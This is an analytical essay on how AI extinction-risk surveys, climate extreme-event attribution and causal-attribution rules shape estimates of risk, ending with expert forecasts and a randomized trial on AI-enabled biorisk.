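A survey at a Harvard talk in March 2026 had several of these problems. Greg Kestin, who moderated the event, and Nate Soares, who gave the talk, wrote the paper reporting it, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book discussed there, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

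Audience members chose from seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. To calculate a mean, Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint. The mean before the talk was 50.5%. If everyone had picked a range at random, the expected mean would have been 50%. The audience presumably didn't answer at random, but a mean so close to the center of the scale isn't strong evidence of what they believed. The scale also can't record very low estimates, so an answer of one in 30 million counts as 2.5%.

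Replacing answers with midpoints can account for at most 10 points of the 34-point difference from the AI researchers' 16.2%, because no range is more than 20 points wide. The ranges may also have influenced which answers people chose. Five of the seven lie above 20%, and an unsure person might have taken the middle one, labeled "roughly a coin flip", as the normal answer.

The "largely unimpeded" assumption could account for some of the rest. An attendee might put the risk at 50% if nobody intervenes and 10% if governments do, and think the two cases equally likely. Their overall estimate would be 30%, but the survey would record 50%.

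The audience itself probably differed even more. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The survey took that sentence word for word from a 2023 public statement, and other pollsters had used it too. In a 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed with it, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Since the wording was the same, differences this large must come mostly from who answered and when, and adjusting for the answer format cannot correct for them.

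Comparing the two surveys of the same audience is more useful. With the same ranges and assumption, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after about an hour of talk and discussion. Some of the 6-point rise may reflect social pressure, since people had just listened to someone argue that AI would kill them. The rise is still about twice the effect that the control wording had on AI researchers.

### Whether experts are harder to move

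The Institute's experiment with odds tested only members of the public. The effect may be smaller among experts, because many had settled views on AI risk before being surveyed. It may also be smaller among superforecasters, whose long practice with probabilities should make them less likely to treat 1% and one in a million as two ways of saying "very unlikely". In the tournament, they gave a median of one in a million for extinction from AI by 2030, even though they were answering in percentages.

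The Harvard results also suggest this. Attendees who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight stayed in the same range and two moved down. But the attendees were responding to arguments, and someone who has heard all the arguments could still be swayed by an unfamiliar answer format. The ranges were also wide enough to hide a change of nearly 20 points.

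Grace and colleagues suggest that expertise and quantitative training might reduce the effect of odds and examples among AI researchers. They also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, so examples of other risks seem unlikely to greatly lower their answers. This inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect because people who already worry about AI have more reason to think about it.

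It is also unclear how many AI experts have settled views. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many highly skilled machine-learning experts had little exposure to core AI safety ideas, and that those least familiar with them were also the least concerned. On extinction, these experts may resemble the college graduates more than the specialists.

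Answer formats do change AI researchers' answers to other questions. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task. A random half of respondents gave the probability that this would happen within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. This twofold difference is much smaller than the 600,000-fold change among the public, but it is as large as the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction.

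Fox and Clemen found that the tendency to split probability equally among the options weakened as people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. As of September 2024, when Rodriguez and Harris published their interview, the Institute had not tried odds with examples on superforecasters or AI experts.

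## How climate science assigns an event to one cause among many

A new rule for assigning cause, unlike a new answer format, changes which events count. Climate scientists have argued about such rules for two decades, because every heatwave has several causes, such as a stalled high-pressure system, dry soil and a warmer climate. In the field of extreme event attribution, they estimate how much human-caused climate change contributed to a particular heatwave, flood or storm. The field's main formulas can also be applied to AI, but climate scientists have far more data to put into them. Even so, they have published very different figures for the same heatwave, sometimes because they disagreed about the climate and sometimes because they were answering different questions.

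### Comparing two climates

The usual method has four steps:

1. Define the event, for example as a summer in which Europe's average temperature exceeds some threshold.
2. Estimate p1, the probability of the event in a given year of the present climate.
3. Estimate p0, its probability in a climate without human influence.
4. Compare the two, either as a risk ratio, p1/p0, or as an attributable fraction, 1 − p0/p1.

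If a heatwave has a 4% chance each year now and would have had a 1% chance without warming, the risk ratio is 4 and the attributable fraction is 75%. Over many years, three out of four such heatwaves are additional to those expected without warming.

Scientists can't observe a climate without human emissions, so they simulate one. They run a climate model many times with human emissions and many times without, then count how often the event occurs in each set. Running these models takes a lot of computing time, and researchers typically manage between 10 and 100 runs of each kind. An event that happens once in a thousand years may not appear in 100 runs, so researchers usually fit a statistical curve to the hottest simulated summers and use it to estimate the event's probability.

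Stott, Stone and Allen's *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003* (2004) was the first well-known study of this kind. It defined the event as a summer at least 1.6°C warmer than the 1961–1990 average across a large part of continental Europe and the Mediterranean. Since records began in 1851, only 2003 had passed that threshold. Encyclopédie de l'Environnement's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* reports that the study estimated a risk ratio of 4 (range 2 to 10), which gives an attributable fraction of 75% (range 50% to 90%). Stott and colleagues were more than 90% confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk.

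The 75% is a share of the event's probability, not of the extra heat or the damage. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's Fourth Assessment Report (2007) noted that the estimate assumed warming had raised average summer temperatures without making them more variable. There was some evidence that European summers had become slightly more variable, which would also make extreme ones more likely.

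### How the threshold changes the answer

Suppose summer temperatures follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and warming moves the whole curve up by one standard deviation (SD). The table gives each threshold as a distance from the old average.

| Threshold | p0, without warming | p1, with warming | Risk ratio | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old average | 50% | 84% | 1.7 | 0.41 |
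| 1 SD above | 15.9% | 50% | 3.2 | 0.68 |
| 2 SD above | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.0 | 0.86 |
| 3 SD above | 0.13% | 2.3% | 16.9 | 0.94 |

The climate and the amount of warming are the same in every row. The attributable fraction rises with the threshold because a bell curve falls by a larger proportion with each step from its center, so the same shift multiplies the probability of a rare event more than that of a common one. After a summer 3 SD above the old average, two scientists who agree on every fact about the climate could therefore report different fractions. One could study "summers at least this hot" and report 94%, while the other could study "unusually warm summers", with a threshold of 1 SD, and report 68%.

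The choice of region also affects the attributable fraction. Temperatures in one city vary more from year to year than the average for a continent, because warm and cool places partly cancel out. If the city's temperatures vary twice as much, the same warming moves its curve by only half a standard deviation. For an equally rare event, 3 standard deviations above the old average, the attributable fraction is 78% instead of 94%.

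### The Russian heatwave of 2010

Western Russia had its hottest July on record in 2010, more than 5°C above average. About 55,000 people died. Two groups of scientists then reached conclusions that seemed to contradict each other.

Dole, Hoerling and colleagues (2011) concluded in *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?* that the heatwave was "mainly due to natural internal atmospheric variability". A high-pressure system had stalled over the region, a pattern called blocking that had accompanied many earlier Russian heatwaves. Dole and colleagues found no warming trend in the region's July temperatures between 1880 and 2009. When they ran climate models with the ocean temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide levels of July 2010, the average response was much weaker than the real heatwave.

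Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou estimated an 80% probability that Moscow's July heat record would not have occurred without climate warming. In *The Moscow Warming Hole* (2011), they explained that they had separated the city's July temperatures into a slowly changing trend and random variation, then simulated the series 100,000 times. Warming since about 1980 had multiplied the expected number of heat records in the most recent decade by five. One in five of those records would therefore have occurred without the warming, so the attributable fraction is 1 − 1/5, or 80%.

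In *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*, Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012) argued that both groups could be right. They used volunteers' computers to run well over a thousand simulations each of the 1960s and the 2000s. A heatwave as severe as the one in 2010 occurred once in 99 years in the simulated 1960s and once in 33 years in the simulated 2000s. The risk had tripled, so the attributable fraction was 67%. But warming had made a once-in-33-years heatwave only about 1°C hotter, a small part of an anomaly of more than 5°C. The heatwave's magnitude was therefore mostly natural, even though most of its probability came from warming. Otto and colleagues called their figures illustrative, partly because the model ran 3°C too hot and they had to correct it.

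In the bell-curve example, warming's share of the anomaly falls from half in a summer 2 SD above the old average to a third in one 3 SD above it, while the attributable fraction rises from 86% to 94%. Accurate headlines based on these two measures can therefore conflict more when the event is more extreme.

The two groups had also disagreed about whether western Russia had warmed in July. If it hadn't, as Dole and colleagues found, then p1 would be about the same as p0 and the attributable fraction would be close to zero. Rahmstorf and Coumou traced this disagreement to how the data had been handled. Dole and colleagues had used temperatures adjusted for the extra heat that cities produce. The adjustment lowered Moscow's warming by 1.8°C in every month, though the city's extra heat is mostly a winter effect. They had also fitted a straight line from 1880, which hid the recent rise. Satellites,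 which don't depend on city weather stations, recorded 1.4°C of July warming around Moscow between 1979 and 2009.

Otto and colleagues also found a warming trend, starting from 1950, so their reconciliation accepts one side's view of the trend. The reconciliation is also easier because Dole and colleagues had claimed less than the headlines suggested. They acknowledged that 50 runs per model were too few to show how the probability of extreme heat had changed, and thought western Russia might be about to enter a period in which such heatwaves rapidly became more likely.

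### Necessary and sufficient causes

Otto and colleagues also suggested saying that 80% of the current risk came from the warming trend, rather than that there was an 80% probability that the record would not have occurred without warming. Their wording describes how often such heatwaves happen instead of making a claim about one heatwave.

Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, set out when scientists can move from the second kind of statement to the first. They used three probabilities that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, had defined in earlier work on causation:

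- The probability of necessary causation (PN) is the chance that the event would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened. It expresses but-for attribution as a probability.
- The probability of sufficient causation (PS) is the chance that the cause would have produced the event, given that neither happened.
- The probability of necessary and sufficient causation (PNS) is the chance that the event would happen with the cause and would not happen without it.

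Under two assumptions, p0 and p1 are enough to calculate all three:

PN = 1 − p0/p1

PS = 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0)

PNS = p1 − p0

The first assumption, exogeneity, is that no third factor creates a misleading link between the cause and the event by influencing both. A falling barometer and rain violate this assumption because low air pressure produces both. Climate simulations meet it because scientists set the greenhouse gas levels themselves.

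The second assumption, monotonicity, is that the cause never prevents the event. For heatwaves, this means that every heatwave that would have occurred in the cooler climate would also occur in the warmer one. Hannart and colleagues consider this realistic for many kinds of weather. If the assumption is false, the formulas still give the lowest possible values of the three probabilities.

Without monotonicity, PN can be higher than the attributable fraction. Suppose a city has 10 heatwaves a century without warming and 20 with it, so the attributable fraction is 50%. If warming never prevents a heatwave, 10 of the 20 would have happened anyway, and PN is also 50%. But if warming rearranges the weather so thoroughly that the heatwaves fall in entirely different years, then without warming none of the 20 would have happened when it did, and PN is 100%.

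These are the three probabilities for the bell-curve example.

| Threshold | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old average | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 1 SD above | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 2 SD above | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 SD above | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Warming is almost always necessary for a summer to pass the 3 SD threshold, but almost never sufficient. When a summer passes the threshold, there is a 94% chance that it would not have done so without warming. Adding the warming to a summer that stayed below the threshold in the cooler climate would give it only a 2% chance of crossing.

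Which probability matters depends on how it will be used. Hannart and colleagues imagine someone who fires a gun in a public place that looks deserted and hits a person a kilometer away. The shot was very unlikely to hit anyone, so PS is close to zero, but the victim would have been unharmed if nobody had fired, so PN is close to one. Courts are concerned with PN, and the usual standard of proof in a civil case is a probability above one-half, which corresponds to a risk ratio above 2. A government estimating what future heatwaves will cost if it does nothing also needs PS, which measures how reliably continued warming will bring them.

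Hannart and colleagues also applied the formulas to the European heatwave of 2003. They picked an annual probability of 1 in 1,250 without human influence and 1 in 125 with it, from a wide range of estimates. This gives a PN of 0.9 and a PS of 0.007. They then changed the event from "a heatwave in 2003" to "at least one such heatwave in the 200 years up to 2003". The probability of that event is about 15% without human influence and 80% with it, so PN and PS are both roughly 0.8. Changing only the definition of the event therefore makes emissions likely to be a sufficient cause as well as a necessary one. The calculation treats all 200 years as if they were as warm as 2003, and Hannart and colleagues expected that a more realistic calculation would lower PS considerably.

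Hannart and colleagues also use their definitions to answer an objection from the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth, who argued that nobody can say carbon dioxide or any other single factor caused a weather event, because every such event has many causes. They reply that this would be true only if a cause had to be both necessary and sufficient. Rare events often have several necessary causes and hardly ever a sufficient one.

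### Taking the weather pattern as given

The probabilistic method groups together all heatwaves above a threshold, whatever kind of weather produced them. Trenberth and another climate scientist, Theodore Shepherd, instead favored the storyline approach, which starts from the weather pattern that actually occurred and estimates how much warming worsened its effects.

Thompson, Ermis and Athanase (2026), in *The need for multi-method extreme event attribution*, describe one storyline method. Researchers run a climate model twice with the winds observed during the event, once in today's climate and once in a cooler one. Temperature and moisture develop freely in both runs. Because the winds match, the difference between the runs shows the effect of the extra warmth. When Storm Boris flooded parts of central Europe in September 2024, a storyline study found that warming had made the storm 9%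 wetter. A probabilistic study found that rainfall on that scale had become 7% heavier and twice as likely. As in Russia, a small change in magnitude accompanied a large change in probability.

Part of the case for storylines is that probabilistic studies make mistakes. According to Thompson and colleagues, these studies tend to miss the influence of climate change because they mix events that arise in different ways. They also work poorly for the most extreme events. In June 2021 a heatwave in western North America broke Canada's temperature record by 4.6°C, and under the probabilistic method it was virtually impossible in a preindustrial climate. When the preindustrial probability, p0, is almost zero, a tiny error in it changes the risk ratio enormously.

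The main drawback of storylines is that they hold the weather pattern fixed, so they can't show whether warming has made the pattern itself more or less common. The probability of a heatwave that depends on a particular pattern has two factors:

P(heatwave) = P(pattern) × P(heatwave, given the pattern)

A storyline study examines only what happens once the weather pattern is in place. Suppose that warming triples the chance of a heatwave whenever a high-pressure system stalls, but halves how often systems stall. The overall risk ratio is 3 × 0.5, or 1.5, so the attributable fraction is 33%. Someone who looked only at the tripling would get 67%. The halving is hypothetical, but Dole and colleagues cited high-resolution models in which such stalling, known as blocking, becomes less frequent over Europe and the Atlantic later this century.

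Some methods fall between the two approaches. One group reran a weather model's forecasts of the 2021 heatwave with lower greenhouse gas levels and cooler starting conditions. The group found that warming had made the heatwave 8 times more likely, while the probabilistic study found 150 times. Part of the gap may arise because the ocean, land and air in the forecasting model had not fully adjusted to the cooler climate.

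The disagreement looks larger on one measure than on the other. The risk ratios differ by a factor of almost 19, but the attributable fractions are 99.3% and 87.5%, only about 12 percentage points apart. A court would get the same answer from both studies on whether the heatwave would probably not have happened without warming, but an insurer would get different answers on how much more often to expect such heat.

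### From heat to deaths

To attribute deaths to climate change, scientists estimate temperatures with and without human influence, then convert both into deaths using records of how mortality rises with heat. Researchers estimated that the summer 2003 heatwave killed about 735 people in central Paris, and that 506 of them (give or take 51) died because of climate change. In Greater London, where the heat was less extreme, the figures were about 315 and 64. By these estimates, climate change accounted for 69% of the deaths in Paris and 20% in London, during the same summer and with the same emissions.

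The 69% is the share of the Paris deaths attributed to climate change, not the increase in deaths. Without climate change about 229 people would have died, so it more than tripled the toll. If the same toll had reflected a 69% increase, climate change would have added only about 300 deaths. The 75% that Stott and colleagues found for the same summer is a share of the probability of such a hot summer, rather than a share of the deaths.

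The number of deaths attributed to human influence depends on the baseline climate. The figure of 506 comes from a comparison with a world without human influence. A lawyer suing over emissions since the 1980s might want a comparison with the climate of that time, which was already warmer. Suppose half the human-caused warming had happened by then, and each equal step of warming multiplies heat deaths by the same factor. About 410 people would have died in that climate, leaving 325 deaths to attribute to the later emissions. Both figures can be correct, because 506 covers all human influence and 325 covers only emissions since the 1980s.

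Researchers also need a baseline for deaths, because heat often kills people who already have heart or lung disease, and doctors may not record heat as a cause. They can subtract the number of deaths expected in a normal summer from the number that occurred. If the "normal" summers were hot, the expected number already includes some heat deaths, so the total leaves them out. Published totals can differ widely even before researchers estimate climate change's share. For the 2021 heatwave in North America, Thompson and colleagues give about 500 deaths, while Eos' *We're Getting Better at Knowing When Climate Change Is to Blame* gives more than 1,400, perhaps because the two counts cover different areas or use different methods. If climate change accounted for 70% of the deaths, it would have killed about 350 people by the first count and more than 980 by the second.

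### The dispute over single events

Roger Pielke Jr., a prominent critic of the field, works at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. In *Is Single Extreme Event Attribution Even Possible?* (2025), he accepts that scientists can detect changes in weather statistics and attribute them to greenhouse gases. But he argues that climate change can't cause a particular storm, just as a change in a baseball player's batting average can't cause a home run.

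Pielke's main argument is that weather is chaotic. Tiny disturbances to the atmosphere grow until, after ten days or so, the weather is completely different. He criticizes a study of Hurricane Dorian, which struck North Carolina in 2019. The study simulated the storm over cooler, preindustrial seas and concluded that climate change had made its extreme three-hour rainfall 8–18% more likely. Pielke objects that Dorian would not have existed in a world without human influence. A different hurricane might have formed that day, or none.

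This objection is reasonable against anyone who claims to know what the weather would have been on a given day in a cooler world. Storyline researchers can reply that they only ask what the same storm would have done in a cooler climate, however it came to be there. The objection has less force against probabilistic studies, which compare how often a kind of event happens in two climates and don't need the same storm to appear in both. Both p0 and p1 are the kind of weather statistics that Pielke accepts. The remaining dispute is whether we can infer anything about one event from a change in the odds for its whole class.

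Chaos undermines the assumption of monotonicity. If the weather in the two climates were unrelated, the chance that a given heatwave would have been absent from the cooler one would be 1 − p0. For the 3 SD summer in the bell-curve example, that is 99.9%, higher than the 94% from the standard formula. By the same reasoning, any small disturbance to the atmosphere long ago would be a necessary cause of almost every later storm, even if it had no effect on the climate. Taken literally, the argument makes but-for attribution too easy. The risk ratio avoids this problem because it equals 1 for a disturbance that leaves the odds unchanged.

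Both sides also question each other's motives, but those motives don't show whether an estimate of p0 is any good. Pielke contends that the field exists only to support lawsuits against fossil fuel companies. Eos quotes Alice Hill, a former federal prosecutor and Obama administration climate official, as saying that the critics want "to keep attribution science out of court" to protect those companies. Money is at stake in lawsuits such as one against ExxonMobil, BP and others over a death in the 2021 heatwave.

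In July 2026 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a new assessment of the field by a committee of 14 experts. Two other members had left under pressure from opponents of the project. The news release, *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (National Academies, 2026), describes considerable progress since the previous assessment in 2016, thanks to longer records, better models and larger sets of simulations. The committee was most confident in attributing extreme heat and cold, followed by heavy rain over large areas. It was least confident in attributing thunderstorms and tornadoes, which are too small for most global models to simulate. It also recommended that scientists agree on a common framework and apply several methods to the same event more often.

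The committee is cautious about some of the cases that Pielke attacks, including individual hurricanes, for which its confidence remains low. VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather* describes a chart on which the committee rated how well scientists understand climate change's effect on each type of extreme weather and how confidently they can attribute a specific event of that type. For every type, even extreme heat, the committee had less confidence in attributing a specific event than in the general understanding.

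## Calculating AI's share when several causes combine

Unlike heatwaves, many of the AI disasters that forecasters describe would involve people's decisions, which creates more ways to assign the cause. Suppose terrorists keep failing to grow a dangerous virus until a chatbot tells them what they are doing wrong. They release the virus, which kills a tenth of humanity. Or suppose an AI early-warning system reports a missile attack that isn't happening, and a president who already feared an attack orders a nuclear strike. Whether AI caused either disaster depends on the rule used to assign cause.

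| AI caused the disaster if | Pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| AI was involved | yes | yes |
| It would not have happened without AI (the but-for test) | yes, if the terrorists would have kept failing | yes, if the president would have waited |
| AI raised its probability | yes, if the advice improved their chances | yes, if the report made a strike more likely |
| AI was the main cause | probably not | debatable |
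| AI acted without human intent | no | unclear |

Counting every catastrophe that involves AI is the easiest rule to apply, but it may soon cover almost all catastrophes. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) discuss a well-publicized 1960 claim that environmental factors cause as much as 90% of cancer. They point out that if "environmental" means everything that isn't genetic, the figure is 100%, because every case has some non-genetic cause. Some LEAP forecasters expected AI to become just as hard to rule out as a cause.

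The rule about human intent is hard to apply to the war because the president meant to launch the missiles, but nobody meant the system to report a false attack. Courts in English-speaking countries face a similar problem when a second person's act comes between a defendant and the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the second act breaks the causal chain only if, among other conditions, it is voluntary, highly blameworthy and independent of any motive the defendant supplied. If the AI system were the defendant, the terrorists would break the chain, but the president probably wouldn't, because the false report supplied the motive.

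### One forecaster, several answers

Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance that a pandemic will kill at least 10% of people by 2100 in a world without AI, and a 5% chance in a world with it. The forecaster expects AI to be involved in four-fifths of the pandemics in the world with AI, and expects a panel of judges to call it the main cause in a quarter of them. Suppose also that people deliberately release every virus that AI helps to make. The numbers are invented.

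| Rule | Calculation | Chance of an AI-caused pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| AI was involved | 4/5 × 5% | 4% |
| But-for test | 5% − 2% | at least 3% |
| AI raised the probability | see below | up to 4% |
| AI was the main cause | 1/4 × 5% | 1.25% |
| AI acted without human intent | 0 × 5% | 0% |

An example with 100 equally likely courses for the century shows why 3% is only a minimum for the but-for test. Each course is played out twice, once with AI and once without. A pandemic happens in five of the runs with AI and two of the runs without. If AI never prevents a pandemic, the two that happen without AI also happen with it, and AI is necessary for the other three. But if AI helps scientists find a vaccine in time to prevent one of those two, only one of the five pandemics would have happened anyway, and AI is necessary for four. The 3-point rise is the number of pandemics AI causes minus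 the number it prevents. In this example the but-for figure can't exceed 4%, because AI plays no part in the fifth pandemic.

AI could lower the total risk of a pandemic and still cause most of the pandemics that occur. Suppose the chance of a pandemic is 5% without AI and 4% with it, and three-quarters of the pandemics with AI would not have happened without it. AI then lowers the total risk by 1 percentage point but is a but-for cause of 3 of the remaining 4 points. A government should consider the 1-point fall when deciding whether to allow the technology at all, and the 3 points when deciding which safeguards to require. Questions about AI-caused catastrophe cover only the 3 points, so someone could give a high answer and still believe that AI reduces the overall risk of catastrophe.

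The attributable fraction in this case is 1 − 5/4, or −25%, although AI was necessary for 75% of the pandemics. As with heatwaves, the fraction is only a minimum for the probability that the cause was necessary. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) points out that this probability can exceed 50% even when the cause doesn't double the risk. According to *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), people who use the fraction to assign cause rarely state the assumptions that would make it equal to the probability of necessity.

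The rule about raising the probability can count events that would have happened anyway. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), someone turns up a dial that makes a bomb more likely to explode, and it explodes. Turning the dial was a cause, even though the bomb might have exploded at the lower setting too. If AI substantially raised the probability of every pandemic it was involved in, this rule would count all 4%.

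The rule can also exclude events that pass the but-for test. Suppose a chatbot persuades terrorists to switch to a virus that is less likely to spread. The new virus happens to cause a pandemic, whereas the original would have failed. The pandemic would not have happened without the chatbot, but the rule excludes it because the chatbot's advice lowered the terrorists' chances of success.

### Two sufficient causes

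The but-for test doesn't work when two causes are each enough on their own, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose two terrorist groups release different viruses in the same week, and each virus kills 12% of humanity. One group used AI and the other didn't. Without AI, more than a tenth of humanity would still have died, so AI fails the test. The other group's virus fails for the same reason, so the test implies that neither virus caused the catastrophe, even though each killed about a billion people.

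This result depends on the death threshold. Together the viruses kill 24% of humanity, so at a 20% threshold both are necessary and both pass the but-for test. When either act alone would have been enough to cause the harm, courts generally set that test aside and hold each wrongdoer liable.

A related problem is preemption, in which one cause acts first and prevents another from having the same effect. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator, and one holds fire after seeing the other shoot. The dictator would have died anyway, so the shot fails the but-for test even though it killed him. The philosopher David Lewis's solution was to trace the steps between the shot and the death. Once the bullet was in the air and the other assassin had stood down, the death depended on the bullet, and the bullet depended on the person who fired it. By the same reasoning, an AI-designed virus would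 count as the cause of a pandemic even if another group had been a month away from releasing its own.

The deadlines in forecasting questions create a similar problem. Suppose a false AI report starts a nuclear war in 2040 that would otherwise have started in 2070. AI is necessary for "a nuclear war by 2050" but not for "a nuclear war by 2100", so extending the deadline removes the war from AI's total.

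Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, give the example of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, 24 of whom develop leukemia within 20 years. Without the radiation, 18 would have developed it in that time. The excess is six cases, or 25% of the total. If the radiation brought every case forward by five years, it contributed to all 24. If it caused six new cases and had no effect on the others, it contributed to only six. Both explanations predict the same totals, so even a perfect comparison group couldn't show which is right.

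Rothman and Greenland's own definition of a cause includes anything without which the disease would not have occurred or would have occurred later. Under that definition, AI would be a cause of the 2040 war whatever the question's deadline.

### Shares that add up to more than 100%

When causes work together, their attributable fractions can total more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people a year.

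| | Nondrinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsmokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

A group of people who both smoke and drink has 12 cases of a disease. If they didn't smoke, they would have 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12, or 75%. If they didn't drink, they would have 4, so alcohol accounts for 8, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142% because six of the cases require both smoking and alcohol and are counted in both shares. Of the other six, three require only smoking, two require only alcohol, and one would happen anyway.

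Real data also produce shares that total more than 100%. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* describes a 1979 study of US insulation workers. Compared with nonsmokers not exposed to asbestos, the risk of lung cancer was about 5 times as high with asbestos alone, 11 times with smoking alone and 53 times with both. For workers with both, removing smoking would have cut the risk by about 90% and removing asbestos by about 80%. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, which pooled 17 studies, found weaker effects. Its figures imply shares of about 80% for smoking and 35% for asbestos, a total of about 115%.

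In the nuclear example, suppose the president would have waited without the false report, and would have dismissed the report if there had been no crisis. The report and the crisis are then each responsible for 100% of the deaths. The crisis's share doesn't reduce AI's, because the shares can add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland describe critics who missed this when they disputed an estimate that workplace exposures cause up to 40% of cancer. The critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and concluded that too little was left for workplace exposures.

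Adding up risks can also count the same disaster twice. The 2022 forecasting tournament had separate questions on AI and engineered pathogens. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives median forecasts for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens of 0.8% among superforecasters and 3% among experts on biological risk. A catastrophe from a virus that terrorists designed with AI could count toward both these forecasts and the ones for AI.

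The shares can total 100% if joint causes get their own category. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) does this for deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan. It assigns 19.7% to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid (a stimulant) alone, 27.1% to the combination and 34.7% to neither. If everyone stopped chewing betel quid, deaths would fall by 45.6%, because the deaths from the combination would also disappear. The slice for "AI alone" in a chart of catastrophic risks would similarly understate how much risk would disappear without AI.

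None of these calculations identifies the main cause. Rothman and Greenland describe a trait called yellow shanks, which chickens develop only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who owns only the susceptible breed and feeds some birds white corn, concludes that the cause is diet. Likewise, terrorists will look like the main cause of a pandemic if everyone has a capable chatbot and hardly anyone wants to start one, while AI will look like the main cause if many groups want to start one and only one gets a capable model. The 1.25% in the pandemic example could therefore change even if the way AI contributes to pandemics stayed the same.

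### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* was the largest survey of experts on this subject when it came out in 2025. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% assuming that by early 2026 AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

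The attributable fraction is 1 − 0.3/1.5, or 80%, which suggests that AI would be responsible for four out of five such epidemics if it had this ability.

The experts also considered safeguards, this time assuming that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median forecast under that assumption was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Measured against the 0.3% risk without AI, AI's implied share falls from 76% to 25%. But screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so the risk without AI would fall below 0.3%, and AI's share of the remaining risk would be higher than 25%.

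### Conditional and causal probabilities

The 80% depends on treating 0.3% as the risk without the new ability, but 0.3% is the experts' overall forecast, which already allows for some chance that AI gains it. If an expert put that chance at 10%, then

0.3% = 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × *x*

where *x* is the risk if AI doesn't gain the ability. This makes *x* about 0.17% and raises the fraction to 89%. (The medians of a group needn't fit this equation exactly.)

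Other differences between the two situations are harder to correct for. The experts estimated the risk in a world where AI passes the test, and such a world may be more dangerous for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of a boom in biotechnology, which would make laboratory equipment cheap and produce the data AI needs to learn virology. The chance of an epidemic is 2% in a boom and 0.1% otherwise, whatever AI can do. AI would pass the test in 80% of booms and 10% of other cases.

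If this expert learned that AI had passed the test, their estimate of the chance that a boom was under way would rise from 10% to 47%, and their forecast of an epidemic would rise from 0.29% to 1.0%. The formula would then attribute 71% of the risk to AI, when the correct figure is zero. In Judea Pearl's notation, the expert has estimated P(epidemic | AI passes), while a causal claim requires P(epidemic | do(AI passes)), the probability if someone gave AI the ability and changed nothing else.

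The real experts probably had a causal effect in mind, because the test measures skills that an attacker could use. But their forecasts don't show how much of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% was due to AI.

Later events provide a rough check on the conditional forecast. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Anyone who accepted the forecast should have put the risk for 2028 at about 1.5%. Yet *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median in a later survey of 77 superforecasters and experts was still 0.3%. The later question should have produced higher answers, since it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Perhaps the new group was less worried from the start, or doubted that the test was a good guide to real attacks.

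That survey accompanied a randomized trial, which can measure a causal effect directly. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet and language models or the internet alone. About four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group without it. The median forecasts had been 27% with AI and 12% without it. After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%.

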